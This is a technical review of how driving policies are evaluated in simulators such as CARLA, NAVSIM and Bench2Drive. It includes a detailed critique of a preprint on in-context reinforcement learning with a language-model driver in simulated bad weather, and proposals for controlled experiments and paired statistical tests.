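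### A time limit for two roads

Crashes are rare, so many tests also score near misses by time to conflict (TTC). For a car at speed $v$ behind a slower vehicle at speed $v_L$, with a gap $d$ between them,

$$TTC = \frac{d}{v - v_L}$$

NAVSIM includes it in a combined score:

$$\text{score} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user, and $DAC$ is zero if it leaves the drivable area. $EP$ measures progress and $C$ measures comfort. $TTC$ is 1 if the time to collision stays above a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. HUGSIM combines similar terms into a score at every step, then multiplies the average score by route completion.

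A fixed threshold treats a dry road and a wet one alike. For a stationary obstacle, the braking formula gives the shortest TTC at which a car can still stop:

$$t_{\min} = \rho + \frac{v}{2\mu g}$$

where $\rho$ is the reaction time. At 50 km/h and with a reaction time of one second, this is 2.0 seconds for a friction coefficient of 0.7 and 2.8 seconds for 0.4.

Suppose a test counts any TTC below two seconds as dangerous. A car approaches a stopped van at 50 km/h, and the van pulls away when the TTC is 2.5 seconds. The car passes the test whether the road is dry or wet. But if the van had stayed, the car could have stopped on the dry road but would have hit the van at about 20 km/h on the wet one. A better score would subtract $t_{\min}$ from the measured TTC and count a negative result as dangerous. The experimenter knows the friction in the simulator, so this takes little extra work.

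### Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive, which Xiaosong Jia and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses short routes so that one crash can't ruin the score for ten kilometres of driving. It has 220 routes in CARLA, each about 150 metres long and containing one critical scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a vehicle cutting in. Each of the 44 scenario types has five routes, so a developer can find out which situations a policy handles badly.

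The routes cover 23 kinds of weather, with fewer than ten routes per kind on average. The rainy routes also have different streets and scenarios from the sunny ones, so to isolate the weather's effect, an experimenter has to run the same route twice and change only the weather settings.

The test also uses the same CARLA maps and types of scenario as the official training recordings. A policy could therefore learn that a certain street bends to the left, and still take the bend correctly when fog hides it. As a result, the test gives little information about how a policy would drive on a foggy street it has never seen.

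An evaluation can hold out a town for testing. Koran and colleagues ran TransFuser++ on the Leaderboard's training routes in one town and its validation routes in another. Collisions made up most of the model's infractions on both sets of routes, and a larger share on the validation routes.

Designers write Bench2Drive's scenarios by hand, and *DriveE2E* criticises this because the traffic may not resemble real traffic. But *DriveE2E* replays recorded vehicles, which don't react to the tested car. In one of its examples, VAD drove straight but accelerated too slowly, and the vehicle behind ran into it. A real driver would probably have braked. The same could happen to a policy that slows down when its camera image gets worse, so replayed traffic can make cautious driving look dangerous.

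### Do open-loop scores predict simulated driving?

*DriveE2E* trained five policies on its scenarios and tested them both ways. The L2 error here is the average over planned paths of one and two seconds.

| Policy | L2 error, open loop | Success rate, closed loop | Driving score, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35.0% | 62.3 |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 29.6% | 61.0 |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47.0% | 77.6 |
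| TCP | 2.56 m | 10.0% | 48.5 |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1.0% | 29.0 |

The two weakest policies had the largest open-loop errors. Among the other three, the one with the largest error drove best, by a clear margin. The rank correlation between low error and success rate is 0.7 (1 would mean identical rankings), but this figure is rough because it covers only five policies.

AD-MLP receives only the car's past motion, not images. Such a policy can score well in open loop on nuScenes, where most drives are simple. It failed badly on the scenarios in *DriveE2E* because they include many turns and encounters with other road users. *DriveE2E* concludes that open-loop tests are worth keeping if the situations are varied and difficult enough. It also found that, across versions of UniAD saved at different points in training, the open-loop collision rate followed the closed-loop results better than the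 L2 error did, though it fluctuated much more.

The same network can also score very differently on a benchmark depending on how its output is used to control the car. TCP produces both a path and direct control commands, and normally combines the two. It succeeded on 10% of the routes with the combination, 25.5% with the path alone and 3% with the commands alone.

*DriveHierarchy* uses "open-loop" in a different sense. It asks 15 VLMs questions about recorded images and compares how well they answer with how well they drive. The rank correlation between question performance and driving score was 0.66 for questions about objects and distances in a single scene, 0.60 for questions that require combining several views or moments, and 0.42 for questions about predicting and ordering events. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.42 could easily be due to chance.

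Most of the models could hardly drive. The best model averaged 12.6 points and the median model 1.1. The best model did reach 43.9 in one of the ten groups of scenarios. The correlations therefore mainly describe differences among models that drive very poorly. Each score also comes from a single run.

A training experiment gives better evidence of a causal link. The team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on the kinds of question it had answered worst, with no training in closed-loop driving, and its driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0. Training on any of the smaller groups of questions raised the score to between 4.6 and 5.2. Because these gains are similar, part of the benefit may come from any additional training on driving scenes rather than the specific skills.

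### Does simulated driving predict the road?

There is much less evidence on this question, and most of it concerns perception. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected real sensor data in bad conditions to compare with simulated data. They drove about 700 kilometres in and around Beijing between December 2023 and January 2024, with a camera, a lidar and two radars. The bad-weather data includes 1,604 frames in fog and 3,404 in light or moderate snow. They also used existing corruption programs to add similar conditions to clear recordings. One of these programs uses imgaug, the image program also used in one of the two UniAD fog tests.

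The simulated data looked noticeably different from the real data. The programs don't reproduce the snow and water that stick to real sensors, or the snow on parked cars. In real snow, flakes added a lot of noise to the lidar data but affected the radar less.

Wang and colleagues write that simulated benchmarks can't assess robustness in the real world, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that their validation confirms simulation-based methods are effective there. Their comparison is also limited because the simulated weather was added to clear drives while the real weather comes from other drives, so the streets and traffic differ as well. And it measures a detector's accuracy on recordings rather than how a car drives.

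*DriveE2E* tested how well a detector trained on simulated images works on real ones. The detector, BEVFormer, scored 0.632 for finding vehicles in simulated images but only 0.129 in real images from nuScenes. A version trained on nuScenes scored 0.591 on the real images. The paper attributes the drop mainly to differences between the cameras and notes that detectors also lose accuracy when they are moved between two real cars with different sensors.

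This is a warning against putting a simulator-trained policy on the road, but it doesn't directly show whether simulator scores are valid. The scores are valid if they rank policies in the same order as road tests would, even if every policy performs worse on the road. *DriveE2E* claims that relative performance is preserved when training and test data come from the same type of sensor. But its comparison includes only one type of detector, so it can't show whether a ranking of detectors is preserved.

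The paper's team has not tested the driving policies on a road. They explain that real traffic never repeats itself exactly, which makes a fair comparison difficult, and that connecting a research model to a real car takes a lot of engineering. The paper rates its simulated weather and lighting as up to 97% similar to the original conditions. But it uses CARLA's built-in weather system and leaves tyre grip out of the comparison, so the figure doesn't measure how realistic braking in the rain is.

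*DriveHierarchy* is more cautious, and warns that strong results on its closed-loop test don't mean a model is ready for real roads.

### A simulator that waits for the model

CARLA can run in two modes. In synchronous mode, the simulation pauses until the program controlling the car triggers the next step. In asynchronous mode, the default, it runs without waiting. Researchers usually choose synchronous mode because the results don't depend on the speed of their computer. However, a model can then take ten seconds to respond while the simulated traffic stands still, so its delay doesn't affect the drive.

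On a real road, a car moving at speed $v$ travels a distance $v\tau$ while its policy spends time $\tau$ computing a decision. At 50 km/h and half a second per decision, that is 6.9 metres. Suppose fog hides a stopped vehicle until it is 30 metres away, and the car needs 25 metres to brake on the wet road. If the simulator pauses while the policy computes, the car stops with about five metres to spare. If the simulator keeps running, the same policy in the same fog and on the same road hits the vehicle at about 14 km/h.

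The scores above don't include this delay. *DriveE2E* reports that a scenario took 103 seconds to run with UniAD and 35 seconds with AD-MLP, but treats this as testing time, not as part of the driving. The largest models in *DriveHierarchy* have more than 70 billion parameters and ran on four data-centre graphics cards in the question-answering tests. To make four decisions per second in a real car, such a model would have to answer within 250 milliseconds.

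Some newer driving models are designed to avoid the wait. AutoMoT, which Wenhui Huang and colleagues introduced in 2026, runs reasoning and action asynchronously, at different rates, so the part that produces the actions can keep steering while the slower reasoning part is still running. This shortens the reaction time, but the reasoning may be out of date when it arrives. In the foggy lane change, the vehicle in the left lane gains 5.6 metres on the car every second, so reasoning based on an image from one second ago would overestimate the gap by 5.6 metres. A simulator that pauses until both parts finish would hide this error too.

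Switching to CARLA's asynchronous mode isn't a good solution, because a slow graphics card could then change the result. It is better to keep the synchronous mode and add a fixed delay. With a computing time $\tau$ and steps of length $\Delta t$, the action at step $t$ comes from an older observation:

$$a_t = \pi(o_{t-k}), \qquad k = \left\lceil \tau / \Delta t \right\rceil$$

If $\tau$ is half a second and each step is 0.05 seconds, $k$ is 10. The experimenter should measure $\tau$ on the kind of computer that would be in the car.

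In a simulator that waits for each decision, computing time doesn't delay the car's reaction, so a slow method can look safer than a simpler one that would have braked earlier on a real road. This is especially important for adaptation through the prompt, because a longer experience buffer usually takes longer to process, and Best-of-N and Self-Refine need several answers per decision.

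## In-context reinforcement learning tested in simulated rain and fog

In November 2025, Khurram and colleagues published a preprint on what they call the first system to use in-context reinforcement learning for a complex practical task. A language model drives through different kinds of weather in the CARLA simulator, with a record of its own decisions and rewards in its prompt. The car scored higher for safety with this record than without it. However, the results give little sign that bad weather had made the car less safe in the first place, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from other changes to the prompt.

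### The LimSim++ platform

The experiment uses LimSim++ (Fu, Lei and colleagues, 2024), an open-source platform for testing language models as drivers. It links CARLA to the traffic program SUMO through a bridging program that keeps the two synchronized. The platform describes the scene in text, including the lanes, the route, and the position and speed of nearby vehicles, and can also supply images from six cameras on the car. The model can answer with an action such as "decelerate", which the platform turns into a path.

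Fu and colleagues had three models drive a route in CARLA's Town06 map. A run failed if the car crashed, drove in the wrong lane or took more than 80 seconds. The driving score, out of 100, combines safety, comfort and efficiency, with deductions for collisions, traffic signal violations and speeding.

| Driver | Input | Success rate | Driving score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 50% | 64.7 ± 16.2 | 2.4 s |
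| GPT-4 | Text | 90% | 78.2 ± 12.2 | 16.0 s |
| GPT-4V | Camera images | 20% | 51.9 ± 21.6 | 13.2 s |
| GPT-3.5 with memory | Text | 100% | 89.2 ± 2.7 | 3.2 s |

GPT-4V did much worse than the models that received text. The team explains that GPT-4V couldn't easily work out how other vehicles were moving from images taken at a single moment. Newer models may handle this better, but the gap shows how much a text description can simplify the driving model's task, even without fog.

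For the memory in the last row, experts corrected wrong decisions from GPT-3.5's earlier runs, and the system copied the three most similar of ten stored cases into each prompt. Without memory, the car once waited at an intersection with no traffic lights until its time ran out, but it drove on when memory was added. The test apparently used the route where the mistakes had happened, so it doesn't show that the corrections would help elsewhere.

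Khurram and colleagues replaced the platform's decision-making with ICRL, which needs no expert. They didn't compare ICRL with the expert-corrected memory, although that comparison would have shown most directly what a driver gains or loses by learning without an expert.

### Two manoeuvres in four kinds of weather

In Town06, the car has to reach the leftmost lane before a highway junction. CARLA's *Town 6* describes the map's large roads as having four to six lanes, so the car has to change lanes once or twice. In Town05, the car starts in one of the right-hand lanes and has to turn left at a four-way intersection.

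The team tested each manoeuvre in clear weather and in slightly, moderately and severely "inclement" weather, with normal, double and triple traffic, for a total of 24 combinations. They don't give the CARLA settings for the weather levels, the resulting visibility or the number of vehicles in normal traffic.

Once per second of simulated time, the language model receives a description of the current scene, the experience buffer and an instruction to maximise its total reward. It then picks one of the five actions listed earlier.

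The description includes exact figures for the car's position, speed and acceleration, the states of the surrounding vehicles, and a sentence about the weather. The team lists camera images among the inputs, but writes in the conclusion that the work focused mainly on text. If the model drove from the text alone, fog couldn't hide a vehicle from it.

The paper doesn't mention reducing tyre friction or making other drivers slow down in bad weather either, and CARLA's weather settings don't reduce friction by default. Unless the team changed these things without reporting it, the severe-weather test differs from the clear-weather test only in one sentence of the prompt and the camera images. In that case, it can show how a language model reacts to being told about bad weather, but not whether the model can drive with poor visibility and reduced grip.

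The description of the driver is also misleading. Khurram and colleagues write that it "has only learned to drive in clear weather and sparse traffic", but they don't describe any such training. The driver is a general language model, so there was no clear-weather policy to adapt.

### Safety, comfort and efficiency

The team scores driving with three formulas from LimSim++. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. Safety depends on the time to conflict, $\tau$:

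$$r_s = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\tau_0}\right)$$

Fu and colleagues set the threshold $\tau_0$ to 5 seconds, while Khurram and colleagues don't give a value. At that 5-second threshold, a car 3 seconds from a collision scores 0.6. Like the fixed time limits discussed earlier, the score doesn't account for tyre grip.

Efficiency compares the car's speed $v$ with a reference speed $v^*$:

$$r_e = \min\left(1, \frac{v}{v^*}\right)$$

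The reference speed is the speed limit or, in regular and heavy traffic, the average speed of the surrounding vehicles. It doesn't fall in bad weather, so a car that slows down for fog on an empty road loses points. This comparison doesn't penalize cars for exceeding the limit. LimSim++ has a separate deduction for speeding, but Khurram and colleagues don't mention using it.

Comfort is the average of four terms:

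$$r_c = \frac{s_{x_a} + s_{x_j} + s_{y_a} + s_{y_j}}{4}$$

Khurram and colleagues define these terms as the car's forward and sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Taken literally, this would give rougher driving a higher score. In LimSim++, the terms are comfort ratings calculated from these quantities, and the team presumably used them the same way.

None of the three formulas measures whether the car made its turn, so a car could miss the junction and still score 1 on all three. LimSim++ can measure route completion and success rate, but Khurram and colleagues report neither, and they don't count collisions.

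It also isn't clear which reward enters the prompt. According to the description of the driver, the language model assigns a reward to its own decision, and a separate module calculates the actual scores, which "may be used for analysis and reward validation". But in the description of the algorithm, the formulas are the reward function, and the system records feedback from the simulation for later steps. The difference matters because, as discussed earlier, self-assigned rewards can reinforce a model's mistakes.

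The timing of the reward is also unclear. The team writes that only the last action of an episode earns a nonzero reward, but also that the driver improves within a single episode through a sequence of rewards. If the reward came only at the end, the model would have no useful feedback until it had finished its first drive. The team doesn't say whether the buffer already contained earlier drives when each test began.

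### A decision worth 0.76

Khurram and colleagues print one prompt and the model's answer. In the prompt, the car is in the fourth lane from the left on a five-lane road with a limit of 13.89 metres per second, or 50 km/h. It is driving at 3.993 metres per second and accelerating at 1.805 metres per second squared, with no other vehicles nearby. The weather is "slightly foggy, rainy, and windy", so the roads are a little wet.

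The buffer contains one earlier decision, "Accelerate", with a reward of 0.76. The model reasons that the car is well below the speed limit and has plenty of space, but should speed up gently because the road is wet. It chooses to accelerate again and scores itself 0.8 for safety, 0.7 for efficiency and 0.8 for comfort. The final reward is again 0.76.

With equal weights, the three scores average 0.767, which rounds to 0.77. The model may have cut off the last digit or used unequal weights. A 40% weight on efficiency would give exactly 0.76, but the paper doesn't specify any weights.

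The model's scores also differ from the formulas' results. At 3.993 metres per second, the efficiency formula gives 0.29 against the speed limit. After another second of the same acceleration it would give 0.42, still far below the model's 0.7. Safety should be 1 because there is no nearby vehicle to hit, but the model's score is 0.8. If these self-assigned scores are the rewards in the buffer, the model is learning from a different measure than the one used in the results.

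The stored situation matches the current one to the last digit of the car's position and speed. It can't be a true record of the previous second, because at the stated acceleration the car would have been about three metres further back, moving at about 2.2 metres per second. The team may have simplified the example for printing. If the real buffer looked like this, it paired past rewards with the wrong situations.

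The example also doesn't show the model learning from the reward. Its reasoning refers repeatedly to the weather but never to the earlier reward of 0.76. Accelerating from 14 km/h on an empty road is an obvious choice even without past experience. The reasoning calls for accelerating "moderately" because of the wet road, but the action list has only one kind of acceleration, so the planner may never receive that adjustment.

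### Results in bad weather

The team compared ICRL with the same language model without ICRL and with the general prompting methods described earlier (chain-of-thought, Best-of-N and Self-Refine). The table gives each town's average over the nine combinations of bad weather and traffic, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Method | Town06 safety | Town06 comfort | Town06 efficiency | Town05 safety | Town05 comfort | Town05 efficiency |
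|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRL | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Best-of-N | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Self-Refine | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Without ICRL | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

ICRL had the highest average safety in both towns. Its best result in the paper was in Town06, where it combined this safety with high efficiency. Best-of-N was almost as safe there but much slower, with an efficiency of only 0.11 in triple traffic and slightly bad weather. Chain-of-thought had the highest efficiency but a safety score of only 0.66.

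The individual results are less impressive. In Town06, ICRL alone had the highest safety score in only one of the nine combinations. It tied with at least one other method at 1.00 in seven others, and in slightly bad weather with triple traffic it scored 0.86 against 1.00 for Best-of-N. In Town05, it led alone in two combinations, tied in four and lost in three, all with double or triple traffic. In severe weather with triple traffic, for example, it scored 0.86, against 0.90 for Self-Refine and 0.89 for Best-of-N.

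ICRL also sometimes scored lower on efficiency. In severe weather with double traffic in Town06, Self-Refine and ICRL had the same scores for safety (1.00) and comfort (0.77), but Self-Refine scored 1.00 for efficiency and ICRL scored 0.74. Comfort in Town06 was lower with ICRL than without it. Khurram and colleagues acknowledge a small loss of comfort in their discussion of the results, but claim in their conclusion that ICRL consistently does better on all three measures.

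The paper also describes the lane change at the Town06 junction. Chain-of-thought and Self-Refine moved left far too late, Best-of-N came close to a collision, and ICRL changed lanes in time for the junction. This description is more useful than the scores because it shows whether the car completed its task. But one passage says Self-Refine was the only method besides ICRL to complete the manoeuvre, while another says only ICRL did. Both passages refer to the same illustration, so it isn't clear whether they describe different drives.

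### Was bad weather the problem?

ICRL can fix a weather problem only if the driver gets worse in bad weather without it, so the next table compares average safety with and without ICRL. Each weather row is an average over the three levels of traffic, and each traffic row is an average over all four kinds of weather.

| Condition | Town06 without ICRL | Town06 with ICRL | Town05 without ICRL | Town05 with ICRL |
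|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Slightly inclement | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Moderately inclement | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Severely inclement | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Normal traffic | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Double traffic | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Triple traffic | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Without ICRL, the car was no less safe in bad weather than in clear weather. In Town06, its average safety was 0.59 across the three kinds of bad weather and 0.37 in clear weather. In Town05, the figures were 0.80 and 0.76. The tests therefore don't show that ICRL can fix failures caused by rain or fog.

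In Town06, traffic affected safety much more than weather did. Without ICRL, average safety fell from 0.99 in normal traffic to 0.21 in triple traffic, but was still 0.98 in severe weather with normal traffic, which left ICRL almost nothing to improve. The results are more consistent with ICRL helping a language model change lanes in dense traffic than with ICRL helping it adapt to weather. In Town05, however, traffic density made little difference without ICRL, and the benefit of ICRL shrank as traffic increased.

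Khurram and colleagues argue that the benefits of ICRL become more evident as the weather gets worse, because it ranks first or second on more of the scores. Counting ties, ICRL did have the best score more often in bad weather than in clear weather: 6 of 18 comparisons in clear weather, 12 in slightly bad weather, 9 in moderately bad weather and 12 in severe weather. But rankings don't measure how much a method helped. In Town06, ICRL raised average safety by 0.63 in clear weather and by only 0.37 in severe weather. In Town05, the gain was between 0.10 and 0.13 in all four kinds of weather.

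The speeds don't suggest more careful driving in bad weather either. With ICRL, average efficiency rose from 0.89 in clear weather to 0.94 in bad weather in Town06, and from 0.81 to 0.88 in Town05. In normal traffic in Town06, it was 0.88 in clear weather and 1.00 in severe weather. A car that had adapted to fog and a slippery road would normally drive more slowly relative to the speed limit. The setup provided little incentive to slow down, because the prompt described the surrounding traffic and the efficiency score rewarded speed.

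A driver without ICRL may become safer in bad weather because the sentence about the weather acts as a warning. In double traffic in Town06, safety rose from 0.05 in clear weather to between 0.50 and 0.56 in the three kinds of bad weather. If the warning only made the model slow down, however, efficiency should have fallen. It fell from 0.65 to 0.07 in slightly bad weather but rose to 0.76 and 0.77 in the two worse conditions. Chance could explain much of this pattern, especially if each score comes from only one or a few drives.

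### Missing runs and an unnamed model

The paper doesn't name the language model, report how many drives each score is based on, or show how much the scores varied. One graph averages rewards "across all episodes" but doesn't give the number of episodes. To repeat the experiment exactly, another team would need to know the model, the prompts for the other methods, the weather settings and the traffic.

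Some of the scores seem to depend on a single encounter. In triple traffic in Town06, Self-Refine scored 0.00 for safety in clear weather, 0.01 in slightly bad weather, 0.46 in moderately bad weather and 1.00 in severe weather. Worse weather seems unlikely to make the same method so much safer, but another car arriving a second earlier or later could easily determine whether a lane change succeeds.

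The very low scores also make it unclear what the team averaged. With a threshold of 5 seconds, a safety score of 0.02 means a time to conflict of 0.1 seconds. A car can't be that close to a crash for a whole drive, so the score probably describes the worst or the last moment. If so, a method that scored 0.02 may have driven well until a single bad decision.

In LimSim++, GPT-4's driving score on the Town06 route had a spread of about 12 points out of 100. If safety scores from single drives had a similar spread, of 0.12, an average over nine drives would have a standard error of 0.04, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.06. ICRL's leads of 0.02 over Best-of-N in Town06 and 0.03 over Self-Refine in Town05 would then be well within chance, but the difference of 0.39 between ICRL and no ICRL in Town06 would not. This estimate is rough because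 the driving score is a different measure and some of the safety scores vary much more.

Chain-of-thought has the same three scores in both towns in slightly bad weather with triple traffic (0.12 for safety, 0.88 for comfort and 1.00 for efficiency), which may also be a copying error. It could be a coincidence, but the towns have different roads and manoeuvres, so the scores need checking against the original data.

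Decision times are also missing. In LimSim++, GPT-4 took 16 seconds per decision on the Town06 route. A car at 50 km/h covers about 220 metres in that time, which is more than the length of the 171-metre lane in the printed prompt. Newer models may answer much faster, but "one decision per second" in the simulation doesn't mean the driver could decide that fast on a real road.

### What else could have helped the driver?

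Without ICRL, the driver loses the rewards, the record of its past situations and actions, and the instruction to maximise its total reward. Its prompt also becomes much shorter. Any of these changes could affect its driving, so the comparison doesn't show that it learned from the rewards.

A later experiment makes this a serious concern. In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, Jia and Li (2026) tested several kinds of memory in HighwayEnv, a simple highway simulator. Their main tests used the language model GPT-4o mini, which made one decision per second, as in the CARLA experiment. They gave the model practice drives, stored lessons from those drives and tested it on 100 new merges. One memory was their own version of DiLu, which retrieves similar past cases. Another, TG-Mem, stores how a scene develops over time.

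| Added to the prompt | Merges without a collision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| Cases from the DiLu-style memory | 67% |
| Cases from TG-Mem | 66% |
| The last four scenes from the current drive | 75% |
| Irrelevant text, about as long as the TG-Mem prompt | 80% |
| One sentence telling the model to drive defensively | 98% |

Both memories appeared to help, but irrelevant text helped more. The sentence about defensive driving worked best because it led the model to choose to slow down in 99.9% of its decisions. A program that always slowed down also avoided collisions in 98% of merges, but it was too slow to meet the researchers' standard for reasonable progress.

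Jia and Li then repeated the memory tests with nine other sets of eight practice drives. Each memory beat the driver without memory in only one of the ten sets, the one in the table. On average, memory reduced the share of collision-free merges by 20 percentage points. A test with one small set of experiences can therefore show a benefit even when the average effect is harmful. Khurram and colleagues don't report how their results varied with the experiences in the buffer.

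In another test, the vehicle ahead braked lightly twice before braking hard. A model with a record of the last few seconds could have recognised the warning and slowed down in time, as a hand-written program did. The language model drivers had this record in their prompts, but none passed any of 20 such drives. Some crashed, while others drove so cautiously throughout that they ran out of time.

These results don't refute the CARLA experiment, because HighwayEnv has no rain or fog, the stored cases had no numerical rewards like those in ICRL, and GPT-4o mini is a fairly weak model. With Llama 3.3 70B, every method avoided collisions in at least 90% of merges. The researchers limit their conclusions to this set-up and name CARLA as a next step. In a small test, they also found that memory helped when the model made a decision every one or two seconds, but worsened its performance when it made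 three decisions per second.

The weather sentence could have a similar effect to the instruction to drive defensively. In the printed example, it appears once in the current scene and again in the buffer. If each entry contains it, a prompt with 20 decisions in the buffer would mention fog and wet roads 21 times, compared with once for the driver without ICRL. This can't be the whole explanation, because ICRL also did well in clear weather and didn't reduce efficiency. But we can't tell how much the rewards added without testing a prompt of the same length that has the same warnings but no rewards.

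### Follow-ups and open questions

There appears to be no published replication of the experiment. *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers a similar subject but tests a different method. A language model reasons about scenes in CARLA in several kinds of weather, while a separate program controls the driving decisions. The paper reports that this reasoning was particularly important in bad weather. The language model also helps revise the rewards for a conventional reinforcement learning controller, so the controller improves through training rather than from examples in a prompt.

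Khurram and colleagues ask how many episodes a driver needs to adapt, how varied they should be and how much their rewards must differ. Their experiment doesn't vary the length or contents of the buffer, so it can't answer these questions. They also ask how best to structure the prompt and whether anything can be guaranteed about ICRL, such as a limit on the reward lost while learning. The guarantee for DPT described earlier doesn't cover a general language model in unfamiliar fog.

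They suggest adding ICRL as a layer on other robot navigation systems and extending it from text to VLMs and VLAs. Using images would test their main idea much more directly, since the driver itself would have to find other vehicles in the fog. Fu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) note in *LimSim Series* that most evidence for driving systems that use language models to learn from experience still comes from simulators.

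## How to test whether an adapted policy is safer

An adapted policy can become safer in one way and more dangerous in another. It might scrape fewer parked cars but hit more moving ones at speed, or avoid collisions by staying in the centre lane and missing its turn. Khurram and colleagues call driving with ICRL safer because it scored better than other prompting methods on a measure based on time to conflict. A short time to conflict is a warning sign, not a harm in itself, so a safety test needs a more specific claim than "safer".

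For the foggy junction, the claim could be that the policy crashes on fewer approaches with its experience buffer than without it, and makes its turn at least as often, when visibility is 50 to 150 metres, the friction coefficient is at least 0.4 and traffic is at a stated density. Without the requirement about turns, a car that never changed lanes could pass the test. The success rate can't replace the crash count, because tests such as those by Fu and colleagues also count a timeout as a failure, so a policy could improve its success rate just by arriving sooner.

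### Four arms

The basic experiment tests the policy with and without adaptation, each in both clear weather and fog. The table gives made-up crash rates, in percent, for three possible results.

| Result | No adaptation, clear | No adaptation, fog | Adapted, clear | Adapted, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation repairs the damage from fog | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptation helps in any weather | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
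| Adaptation helps in fog but harms in clear weather | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

An experiment run only in fog would find a drop from 10% to 5% in all three cases. If $C_0$ and $F_0$ are the crash rates without adaptation in clear weather and fog, and $C_1$ and $F_1$ are the rates with it, then

$$\text{loss} = F_0 - C_0, \qquad \text{gain in fog} = F_0 - F_1, \qquad \text{gain in clear weather} = C_0 - C_1$$

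An experimenter can call a gain in fog a repair only after finding that fog made the unadapted policy less safe. In the second row, fog did not make it less safe, so the adaptation may be useful but can't have repaired any damage from fog. The ICRL results in CARLA look most like this row, because the driver without ICRL was no less safe in bad weather than in clear weather.

If there is no loss, the experimenter can make the fog denser or the road more slippery until one appears. The drives used to choose these conditions must be separate from those in the final test. If someone tries 20 fog settings and keeps the one in which the unadapted policy crashed most, part of that high crash rate is bad luck, so the rate would probably fall in a second test even without adaptation.

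### Isolating the effect of the rewards

The four arms can show that the adapted policy drives better, but not that it learned from its trajectories. Testing that requires more arms, each of which changes the prompt in only one way.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Same buffer, with the rewards shuffled among its entries | Whether it matters which action earned which reward |
| Trajectories from another drive | Whether the car needs its own experience in this weather |
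| Prompt of equal length, without rewards | Whether past scenes, repeated weather warnings or sheer length explain the gain |
| A simple rule that slows the car in fog | Whether the language model adds anything to ordinary caution |

Shuffling the rewards keeps the situations, actions and average reward the same. If the policy drives just as well with shuffled rewards, it isn't learning which actions worked. But the test is useless if the rewards hardly differ, as in the example Khurram and colleagues print, where swapping the two rewards would change nothing. The experimenter should therefore report how much the rewards in the buffer vary.

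The trajectories from another drive should include one set recorded in the same fog and one in clear weather. If both help equally, the buffer probably works as general driving examples. The equal-length prompt also needs two versions, one with the real scenes and actions and one with irrelevant text, because irrelevant text helped more than either memory did in Jia and Li's main test.

The simple rule can use the stopping formula to cap the car's speed. If the car recognises an obstacle at 30 metres and takes one second to react, on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, it can stop in time from about 43 km/h, so the rule would set the cap there. A language model with a long prompt should have to beat this rule, because the rule needs less computation, runs faster and is easier to check.

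Koran and colleagues used a similar control when they added a collision detector to TransFuser++. They trained a second copy on the same collision data but left out the detector's signal. On long routes, this copy scored 4.38 out of 100, compared with 4.44 for the original and 5.07 for the version with the signal. The extra training alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

### Matched drives

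Some approaches to a junction are harder than others, which can hide the effect of adaptation. The experimenter should therefore test each arm on the same routes, with the same starting positions, weather and random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), and compare the arms route by route.

When comparing crashes, only the routes where exactly one of the two policies crashed are informative, so McNemar's test uses just those. Let $b$ be the number of routes on which only the unadapted policy crashed, and $c$ the number on which only the adapted one did. If adaptation made no difference, each of these $b + c$ routes would be equally likely to fall in either group.

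Suppose the unadapted policy crashes on 22 of 220 routes and the adapted one on 11. If both crash on nine of the same routes, then only the unadapted policy crashes on $b = 13$ routes and only the adapted one on $c = 2$. If adaptation makes no difference, a split at least this uneven has a probability of 0.7%. If both crash on only one of the same routes, then $b = 21$ and $c = 10$, and the probability is 7%. The first result is much stronger evidence that adaptation changes the crash rate, even though the totals are the same.

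Matching works less well if the same seed doesn't produce the same drive, and in CARLA it often doesn't. CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018) described experiments as "reproducible, but not entirely deterministic", though the variation was generally not very large. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between runs with identical starting conditions, and identified collisions and computer load as major causes. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA's pedestrians move at random even when the seed is fixed.

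In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same seed and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics engine calculated different movements. Each run would still have counted as a drive with at least one crash. The number of such drives may therefore be a less noisy measure than the driving score, but this is a single case, and random pedestrians or a busy computer can also change what happens before a crash.

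The size of the variation depends on the benchmark. The documentation for LEAD, a set of driving models and tools for CARLA, gives rough figures of 1 to 2 points on Bench2Drive's short routes, about 1 point on the Town13 routes and 5 to 7 points on a benchmark called Longest6 v2. Even 1 point matters on Town13, because the scores Koran and colleagues report there are only around 5. NAVSIM avoids this variation because, as *CLOVER* (2026) notes, its official evaluation always gives the same score for the same trained model.

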